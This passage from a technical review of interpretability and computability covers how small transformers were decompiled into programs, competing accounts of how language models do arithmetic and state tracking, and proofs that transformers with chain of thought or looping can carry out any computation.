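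The same pattern appeared among models trained on the same task. For copying without repeats, a two-layer model with one head per layer generalised almost perfectly, and the researchers could decompile it into a program. A larger model, with four layers of four heads each, was also perfect on the training lengths but scored 0% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the researchers could not decompile it.

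The link was weaker for formal languages. Models generalised on 14 of 17, but decompilation succeeded on only 9 of those 14. It failed on the other five because fixing the divisor in layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. Three of the nine successes provide no evidence about attention. For strings such as "101010", each token determines what may follow, so the program is just a table that maps the current token to the permitted next ones.

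One of the five failures also fits poorly with the theory. The model trained on a version of flip-flop scored 100% on strings of 101 to 150 tokens, although the task has no C-RASP program and transformers had failed on it in the 2024 experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy to expose the model's errors. If so, a high score on random strings can hide a model's failures, and the 90% criterion relies on random strings too.

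The researchers found further exceptions when they trained ten models with the same design on each of the eight tasks, from different random starting points. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised. On copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, all ten generalised but the researchers could decompile only seven.

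The test itself may explain part of the link between generalising and having a readable program. It required the program to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that fails beyond 50 may behave too erratically there for any short program to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths and poor on the longest inputs. When a program had to match them only up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. A model that fails to generalise can therefore still have a readable program for short inputs.

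### The copying program

The decompiled program for copying strings that have no repeated tokens uses the induction mechanism, as Zhou and colleagues had predicted. For example, after copying the "k" in "k p d", it finds the original "k" and outputs the token that followed it, "p".

The program needs a special case for the separator between the string and its copy, so that it begins with the first token. A constant bias towards the end marker stops the program when there is nothing left to copy. All the matrices in this program could be replaced by primitives, and the resulting program agreed with the model on 94% of inputs.

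Matching a single token isn't enough if tokens can repeat. For strings in which tokens can repeat but each pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, a checkpoint from training gave a program that matches the current and previous tokens separately and adds the two scores. The right position scores highest because it matches on both. The finished model used a different program, in which an MLP operation first combines three neighbouring tokens into one variable. Further training had therefore changed the algorithm with almost no change in accuracy.

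### The bracket program

For brackets nested at most four deep, the model has to output every symbol that may come next. The decompiled program has four lines and uses a single attention step, which averages all tokens so far. An element-wise operation then compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker:

another "(" is allowed if share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of the start marker

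")" is allowed if share of "(" > share of ")"

the string may end if the two shares are equal

After "(()(", there are five tokens including the start marker. Opening brackets make up 3/5, closing brackets 1/5 and the marker 1/5. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another bracket may open. One may also close, but the string can't end yet. The start marker occurs once, so the program uses its share as the size of a one-bracket difference at the current length. The program agreed with the model on 99% of inputs.

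The researchers could not replace the element-wise operation with a primitive, so they fed it sample inputs and interpreted its behavior as the three conditions. In the model for brackets nested at most two deep, attention gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, and later lines of the program have to compensate. The program was still perfect up to 150 tokens, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such unequal weights may eventually cause errors on longer strings.

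### How much a line can hide

The number of lines understates how complicated these programs are, since a line may contain a large table or a small neural network. Across all the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of the projections to output scores and 19% of MLP operations. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one of them contains a learned table with a score for every pair of about 150 numbers. That table is easy to read because it follows a pattern. The scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the program usually picks the next number in order.

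Making programs more readable sometimes reduced their accuracy. A program for the interleaved majority task agreed with its model on 92% of inputs after pruning, but on only 80% after the researchers inserted primitives. Agreement for a counting program fell from 94% to 86%. Each task had another program that stayed above 90%, so both still count among the eight successes.

The largest models had four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on a language model. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to learn grammar and facts as well as procedures, but they consider it plausible that such models contain short programs for particular tasks. By their formula, the unpruned translation of GPT-2 small would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages would avoid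 writing out these lines, but a single token–token table would still be as large as the ones Elhage and colleagues multiplied out. Unlike the sorting table, it might have no simple pattern.

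## How can we tell an algorithm from a collection of shortcuts?

Huang and colleagues decompiled small transformers into short programs, but nobody has done this with a language model, so claims that language models carry out algorithms rest on circuits, patching and test scores. There are two reasons to doubt such claims. A model may get its answers from many partial rules that work on the inputs tested, without following a general procedure. If it does follow one, the same evidence may also fit a different procedure.

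### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of the first doubt, because people have general methods for it but a model could solve many problems without one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the models completed correctly, with numbers that the models process as single tokens.

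Attention heads do little of the calculation when Llama3-8B does arithmetic. A few heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how highly it scored the right answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those later MLP layers were enough to produce the answer.

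Most of these neurons follow a rule that covers only part of the problem. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

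The researchers then removed all the neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other prompts. The loss was partial because the model also uses other heuristics on each prompt. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a prompt reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

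The model's mistakes were harder to explain. Llama3-8B's wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average than its right ones, although the researchers had suspected that it fails when too few heuristics apply. When the model was wrong, those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. An exact procedure wouldn't fail in this way, although a noisy version of one might.

The result depends on categories the researchers defined after looking at the neurons. It also comes from models that process each number as a single unit and so cannot add digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that split numbers into digits might work differently.

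### The same sums on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number a mainly through nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

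Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T numbers. Together with the linear component a, these circles form a generalised helix.

On this account, the models add numbers by adding angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. For 17 + 28, the numbers sit at 7 × 36° = 252° and 8 × 36° = 288° on the dial with period 10. The angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 61.2° and 100.8°, and their sum of 162° corresponds to 45. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, so dials with shorter periods help to separate 45 from 44 and 46.

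To test the representation, the researchers patched the fitted helix for one number into a run on another. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the corresponding answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

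They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. When formulas based on the helices replaced the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, which is how the MLP layers turn two helices into a third. They suspect the layers use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Their results show what the model represents and where the sum appears, but don't establish how the model computes it.

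The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads only the periodic feature with period 2 will look like a heuristic for even numbers, and one that also reads features with longer periods may look like a heuristic for a range. The small heads that He and colleagues found for "36+62=" are consistent with this. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. The models' scores are also evidence against a reliable algorithm. Llama3.1-8B was right on 98% of the sums, but GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, tested on numbers below 100, were right on only 80.5% and 77.2%.

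### Shortcuts that are exact

A shortcut need not be a bad approximation. Many procedures read an input one symbol at a time and keep a state, which they update by a fixed rule:

new state = δ(old state, next symbol)

A machine with a finite number of states updates its state once for each symbol it reads. A hundred symbols therefore take a hundred updates in order, but a transformer may have only a dozen layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a "shortcut" if it needs far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. They proved that a shortcut exists for every such machine.

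A transformer can combine the updates before applying them. Each symbol stands for a function from old states to new ones. One layer can combine neighbouring pairs of these functions, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and seven layers can cover 2⁷ = 128 symbols. Parity needs only one layer, because attention can count the 1s and the MLP can look up whether the count is odd. For other machines, such as one that tracks every reordering of five objects, no fixed number of layers works at all lengths for a transformer of reasonable width. The proof assumes that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is widely believed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) builds more complicated machines from simpler ones. If a block of layers can track each simpler machine, a stack of these blocks can track the combination, with an MLP as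 a lookup table between them.

Training can find accurate shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines on sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on every machine. Training used at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

But the solutions were brittle. In the training data for parity, each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1. When the researchers changed that probability, accuracy fell even on strings no longer than those in training, and the errors depended on how many 1s a string contained. We would expect this from a model that counts the 1s and looks up the answer, because it has no answer for counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a state one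 symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy on both tests. So did a transformer that the researchers trained to write out each intermediate state and to attend mostly to recent ones.

Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd is an algorithm by any ordinary standard, but the trained model seems to carry it out only for totals that appeared in training. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks follow the constructions in the proofs, though some attention patterns matched them.

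### Tracking a series of shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of models that do a harder version of this task. The model receives a series of shuffles of three or five objects and must give their order after each shuffle. Before examining the models, the researchers worked out what observable signs several possible methods would produce.

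| Method | How it works | What a linear classifier should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one shuffle per layer | The share of readable states grows by the same amount in each layer |
| Parallel | Use a fixed number of layers for any length | All states become readable at the same layer |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring shuffles, then pairs, then fours | The share of readable states doubles with each layer |
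| Parity-associative | Find the parity first, then work out the rest associatively | Parity is readable early, and the share of readable states doubles |

Parity is useful here because it rules out half the possible orders. Every shuffle amounts to a series of swaps, and for any given shuffle the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. With three objects, knowing whether it is odd or even leaves three of the six orders.

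The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 shuffles. Classifiers and patching gave consistent results, showing that some models used the associative method and others used the parity-associative one. They found no sign of the sequential method, which a person would use. In some cases, models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different methods. Only the parity-associative models had early heads that attended to the odd shuffles, as counting them would require.

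Models that first learned to predict only parity went on to use the parity-associative method, even when they would otherwise have learned the other one.

Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full order did, which fits a method that computes the two separately. Li and colleagues warn that a model without a method's signature doesn't use that method, but a model with the signature may still do something more complicated. They also leave open whether models use either method to follow situations described in ordinary language.

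### A rule with one case missing

Researchers have tested the strongest form of the claim that all these models interpolate, meaning that they judge new inputs by their similarity to training examples. They used a rule for which this method gives wrong answers.

The task is to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, over several time steps. A cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, so it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The researchers never showed the model the result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose result is 1. The patterns most like it, 011, 101 and 110, all give 0. Overall, four of the seven visible patterns give 0. The researchers proved that nearest-neighbour methods and a broad class of related ones must get the missing case wrong. The model's only clue to the missing result is that a wrong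 value for 111 spoils its predictions for visible cells at later steps.

With long training, two-layer transformers reached at least 70% accuracy on the missing case, the threshold for success, in 47 of 60 runs. Those 60 runs covered six of the eight patterns. On the other two, models had succeeded in 8 of 20 shorter runs. The researchers then examined two models that were 100% accurate. A formula fitted to the models' output had the form of XOR. In one set of tests, a linear classifier could read the XOR of the three cells with 57% accuracy after the first layer and 98% after the second, and removing the second layer reduced accuracy on the missing case to zero.

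Recovery was far more reliable when the models passed their predictions to the next step as probabilities instead of definite 0s and 1s. Language models don't normally train like this, so a second experiment used ordinary next-token training. It had seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each problem applied two of them in a row. The researchers withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. The model had to work out from the numbers which two operations the problem used, apply them to a new number and write down the steps.

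The transformers averaged 41.8% accuracy on withheld pairs, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best similarity method averaged 4.3%, and nearest neighbours scored zero. For one pair, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% when the model had to name the operations without writing the intermediate results.

This disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but the operator results are unimpressive. A simple program that collected each operation's table from the training examples and then tried every pair was right at least 99% of the time on the seven pairs reported in detail, so the transformers missed much of the information in the data. We also can't infer how a language model adds from a rule with eight cases.

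### Two ways to add on a clock face

People may disagree about which general method a model uses, even when it clearly has one. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59. The networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers described two ways of using these circles to add.

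In the Clock method, the network adds the two angles, as above. In the Pizza method, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. The scores for a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or 30° on a 12-hour clock. Both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 have the answer 1. The Clock method gives this answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza method gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the Pizza score is 0 for every candidate, because the numbers lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

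This predicts where a Pizza network should fail. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles from a network with constant attention weights. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for some differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because circles with different spacings fail at different differences. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, while the Clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b, which suggests that it used the Clock method.

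Later work challenged the distinction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and together the groups single out one answer.

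Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. When they looked at all the neurons in a group together, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs in both networks. Plotted along those directions, the inputs filled a disc, which is what adding two positions on a circle produces. The Clock method would have produced a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

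The networks still behaved differently when reduced to single circles, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The dispute also matters for language models, because if even the standard example of a Clock network doesn't add angles in the way its name suggests, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate is a serious gap. The dispute also weakens the contrast between algorithms and heuristics. Evenness, last digit and approximate size are each partial clues, but if together they always single out the right answer, combining them is an algorithm.

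### Several explanations for one network

Attention patterns can be misleading for a similar reason. The textbook way to check nested brackets of several types, such as "([])", is to keep a stack of open brackets and match each closing bracket to the most recent one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that two-layer transformers trained on such strings typically don't show a pattern of attending to the most recent open bracket. A completed pair has no effect on what may come next, so many attention patterns can work as long as they satisfy a balance condition. The paper proves that, for a two-layer model with a simple first layer, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions at every length.

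The stack is therefore one solution among many, and its absence from an attention map isn't evidence that the model lacks a general method. Examining components one at a time can't show whether the model has a general method, because the balance condition concerns how their contributions combine. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded balance, the models did better on longer strings.

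In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network, using networks small enough to list every candidate. These were MLPs without attention, trained on simple logical functions. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out one explanation either, because several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

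XOR shows how easily two different algorithms can seem to explain the same network. It can be computed as "one of the two, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These give the same output for every input and differ only in their intermediate results, and a small network may contain signals that could be read as either set. Larger models might reduce this ambiguity, since a longer computation has more intermediate results to match, but they also contain far more components that could match by chance. Méloux and colleagues could count the alternatives only because their networks were tiny.

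### Finding inputs that separate the explanations

Researchers can test a model on longer inputs, but a model that fails may still have followed an algorithm. If a method doubles the number of steps it can combine with each layer, the number of layers limits the input length it can handle, so researchers should check whether the model fails at the length the explanation predicts. In principle, a 12-layer model such as Pythia-160M could combine 2¹² = 4,096 shuffles in this way. The models that Li and colleagues trained on 100 shuffles failed soon after 100, so depth alone doesn't explain the limit. The method they learned must depend on something else that changes with length.

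Deleting parts can't settle the question either. Overlapping heuristics can compensate for a removed part, as the backup heads in GPT-2's two-person circuit do, so a small drop in performance could come from either an algorithm with backup parts or a collection of partial rules. Removing the suspected backups at the same time gives a better estimate of what the parts do, but it doesn't show how they work together.

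Replacement is a stricter test if there is a good alternative to compare against. The helix passed this test on addition, where it outperformed nine directions chosen only to fit the activations. It did worse than those directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the models use additional structure for other tasks.

We can tell apart explanations that agree on ordinary inputs by comparing the failures they predict. The Pizza formula predicted in advance which differences between a and b would make a single circle fail. The heuristic account of arithmetic doesn't yet make such a precise prediction. Nikankin and colleagues could say only that the heuristics' total push tends to be weaker when the model answers wrongly.

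Such failures may never appear unless someone looks for them. Among random strings of 100 bits, only about one in 30,000 has fewer than 30 or more than 70 ones. A model that had memorized the parity of only the counts from 30 to 70 would therefore score almost perfectly on random tests. An adversarial tester who suspected that the model counts the ones would try a string with 80 of them.

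## Can a transformer in principle run any program?

Each of the small transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled contains a single program. A general computer takes the program as part of its input, so the same machine can sort a list or multiply numbers. Whether a transformer could work like this is a mathematical question, because people can choose the weights by hand and prove what the model will do.

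Alan Turing described the standard model of a general computer in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its next action in the table:

δ(state, symbol read) = (new state, symbol to write, move)

The move is one cell left, one cell right or none. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the last digit in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left, still carrying. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1010, then 1000, then 1100.

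That machine can only add 1. A universal Turing machine also has a fixed table, but it reads another machine's table from its tape and carries out those rules. To imitate a universal machine, a system needs a finite set of rules, memory that can grow without limit, and as many steps as the program takes. A transformer's weights can store the rules, since an MLP layer can act as a lookup table, and its text can serve as the tape. The number of steps is the difficulty, because a 12-layer model does 12 rounds of computation in one pass, however many the program needs.

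### What a single pass cannot do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, in a single pass, a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. This holds for transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose numbers have a few more bits each time the input length doubles. A million positions need about 20 bits, for instance.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) connects these circuits to transformers by explaining that an attention layer computes weighted averages over all positions, and that the circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth. Transformers and these circuits can both do many operations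 in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

With less precision, the limit is tighter. According to *LED* (2026), a transformer with a constant number of bits stays within AC⁰, a class that has no majority gates and cannot compute parity. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) similarly finds that fixed-precision models without position encodings cannot compute parity or any other modular count, whatever their depth or width. Liu and colleagues' one-layer parity solution therefore depends on numbers precise enough to hold the count.

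Researchers think a transformer cannot evaluate nested logical expressions of every length in a single pass. In ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ∼ means "not", the outer "and" depends on the values of both inner brackets. Deeper nesting creates longer chains of such dependencies. This task, like tracking five objects as they are shuffled, is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If fixed-depth TC⁰ circuits could evaluate every expression, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

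The argument assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which apparently remains unproven, although AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory during 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the question as open in August. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science up to October 7, and none of them separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NP.

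According to *TC0 wires*, it would be enough for a proof to show that, for some fixed ε above zero, circuits for evaluating expressions need at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth. That is only slightly more than one wire per input symbol.

Even if the assumption holds, researchers don't know exactly what a transformer can compute in one pass. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* places the finite-state machines that transformers can track within a "solvable" class, roughly those built from cyclic counters and memories that can be overwritten. Researchers don't know whether transformers can track every machine in that class.

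The limit applies when a fixed model must handle inputs of every length. A transformer can still succeed up to a given length. With enough layers, for example, it can evaluate every expression nested ten deep.

### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass for each token, so it can take as many steps as it has room to write. Pérez, Barceló and Marinković (2021) gave the basic construction in *Attention is Turing-Complete*. Their transformer produces one record for each step of a Turing machine, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes. The record contains the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved.

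The transformer cannot erase earlier records, so it has to compute the tape's current contents from them. Suppose the head starts in cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now in cell 1, where it last was at step 2, so the cell contains whatever the head wrote then. If the head had never been in cell 1 before, the cell would still contain the original input.

Attention can do this lookup in two stages. One head averages the moves so far, (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, to give the cell number divided by the number of steps. A later head finds the most recent record from the same cell and copies its symbol. An MLP layer then looks up δ.

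The averages have different divisors at different steps, which makes it hard to tell whether two records concern the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this in a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by using layer normalisation to remove the divisor. In simplified form, scaling the vector (x/t, 1/t) to length 1 gives

(x, 1) / √(x² + 1)

where x is the cell and t the step. The result no longer depends on t. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells match and smaller if they don't. It is 0.99 for cells 2 and 3, but 0.999999995 for cells 100 and 101. Longer tapes therefore need more precise numbers, and attention must respond to tiny differences in score.

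Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that what the model can compute depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains very little, and *LED* still gives TC⁰ as the limit. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can run any finite-state machine, including one that tracks five shuffled objects. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. With no bound on steps, it can carry out any computation.

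Their proof needs two changes to the usual design. A position cannot attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a selected part of the residual stream. The proof also uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among positions that tie for highest.

Real models use softmax instead. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax by adding a chain of thought to C-RASP, the counting language from the earlier section on short programs. With only a causal mask, these models can carry out any computation on inputs made of a single repeated letter, but not on arbitrary strings. Adding a relative position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are, extends this ability to arbitrary strings.

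### A computer with one instruction

A transformer can also repeat steps by looping, which means running the same layers again on their own output. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) used this to build a small computer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. The input is a row of vectors divided into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions. Each vector in the memory and the instruction list has an address, and the scratchpad holds the address of the next instruction.

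The simplest version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ a, b, c ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program continues at instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, programs that use only SUBLEQ can compute anything a Turing machine can. For example, three SUBLEQ instructions can add x to y using a spare cell z.

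| Instruction | What it does | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| SUBLEQ x, z | z becomes z − x | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| SUBLEQ z, y | y becomes y − z | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| SUBLEQ z, z | z becomes 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

(Each instruction names the following line as its jump target, so the branch makes no difference here.)

One trip round the loop carries out one instruction:

1. A head in the scratchpad attends to the instruction whose address matches the program counter, and copies a, b and c.
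2. Attention finds the memory cells at addresses a and b and copies their numbers to the scratchpad.
3. MLP layers subtract one number from the other.
4. The memory cell at address b attends back to the scratchpad, and the result replaces its old contents.
5. MLP layers check whether the result is zero or less and set the program counter to c or to the next line.

The reading and writing depend on how the addresses are encoded. Each is a list of 1s and −1s, so 1,024 cells need ten entries. An address has a dot product of 10 with itself and at most 8 with any other. If the QK circuit multiplies these scores by λ, the right cell gets a share of

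1 / (1 + e^(−2λ))¹⁰

of the attention when all 1,024 addresses compete. That is 28% for λ = 1 and 99.95% for λ = 5. Softmax can thus come as close to hard attention as the program needs, and further layers can round off the remaining error before it builds up.

Giannou and colleagues also built a version with a richer instruction. This version needs 13 layers and can run a calculator, a linear algebra library and a training algorithm with backpropagation. Neither version uses a causal mask, because memory cells must be able to read from the scratchpad regardless of its position. A chat model, like the construction by Pérez and colleagues, can only add new text after the old.

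A larger memory needs longer addresses and therefore a wider transformer. Each transformer built this way has a fixed amount of memory, as a laptop does. Only the whole family, with one transformer for each memory size, matches the Turing machine's unlimited tape.

A loop doesn't always need one pass per step of the original procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can run any finite-state machine if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The associative method that Li and colleagues found in trained models saves steps in the same way.

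### Removing one level of brackets per pass

Looping also lets a transformer evaluate the nested expressions that a single pass is thought unable to handle. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a one-layer transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates fully bracketed logical expressions of any length and depth. Each pass replaces all the innermost brackets with their values.

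In the earlier example, ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), the model first counts brackets from the left, adding 1 for each "(" and subtracting 1 for each ")". The count reaches its maximum of 2 inside both inner brackets. A second count from the right includes the closing brackets that the first one misses. Together the two counts mark exactly the tokens of (1 ∨ 0) and (∼0), and the model treats each run of marked tokens as a separate group.

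Within a group, attention adds up the tokens and puts the sum at the operator's position. For (1 ∨ 0), the sum contains one "1", one "0" and one "∨". Order doesn't matter for "and" and "or", so the sum is enough for an MLP layer to look up the answer, 1. The model writes the answer at the operator's position, clears the rest of the group and leaves everything outside it unchanged. After the first pass, the expression is (1 ∧ 1). The second pass gives 1, and the model stops because no brackets remain.

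The number of passes equals the depth of nesting, so more deeply nested problems need more passes, as expected from the TC⁰ argument. The proof relies on an unusual architecture with all-or-nothing marking of groups, attention without softmax, and a position encoding designed to count brackets. It also requires the input to be fully bracketed and each operator to have at most three inputs.

Ito and colleagues' model isn't a universal computer, though they call Boolean expressions a "universal symbolic computation". A Boolean expression can represent any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of inputs, but a Turing machine's program covers inputs of every length, can run for an unpredictable time and can use unlimited memory. The model only simplifies the expression it receives, which gets effectively shorter with every pass.

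### Programs in the prompt

In the construction by Pérez and colleagues, the weights encode one particular Turing machine, so a different program needs a different transformer. But if that machine is universal, one transformer is enough, and users can put their programs in the prompt. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer of fixed size and proves that every computable function has a prompt that makes this transformer compute it.

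If a Turing machine takes t steps, the transformer needs to write at most on the order of t log t tokens, so using one model for all programs adds little computation compared with building a model for each. The proof assumes hard attention, unlimited context, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. The researchers designed the transformer themselves, and its prompts are programs in a special code, so the theorem doesn't cover English prompts to a commercial model.

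In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a model of computation that works on a queue of symbols. At each step, it reads the first few symbols, adds new ones to the back according to a rule, and removes the first symbol. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine. They then wrote one system prompt and checked that Gemini, always choosing its most likely token, applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

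The list of rules is finite, so 2,027 successful checks cover every step of every program, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. But the queue is stored outside the model. In ordinary generation, the model's window always includes the text it has just written. Here, a short window moves along the queue while new symbols go to the far end, which may be millions of tokens away. A dictionary with 2,027 entries would be just as universal if it were applied to the queue in the same way.

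*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) starts from a kind of task that language models already do from a prompt. Given one example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the model must turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The same method should work with meaningless symbols, where knowing English doesn't help.

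Their solution is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action to take when it holds. They wrote the rules in a new language called PSL. One compiler translates PSL into instructions about queries, keys and values, and another turns those into the weights of a transformer that has only attention layers and uses all-or-nothing attention. They proved that PSL is Turing-universal and described transformers for both a given Turing machine and a universal one.

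Every weight in these transformers has a known function, as in models compiled from RASP. Smolensky and colleagues leave open whether trained language models use the same mechanisms.

### One model for inputs of every length

Many of these proofs let something grow with the input, such as the number of digits or the size of the model. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this amounts to using a different transformer for each maximum input length, whereas people use one model for all inputs. They ask what a single transformer can do on inputs of every length if it uses softmax attention, a standard position encoding called RoPE and a chain of thought.

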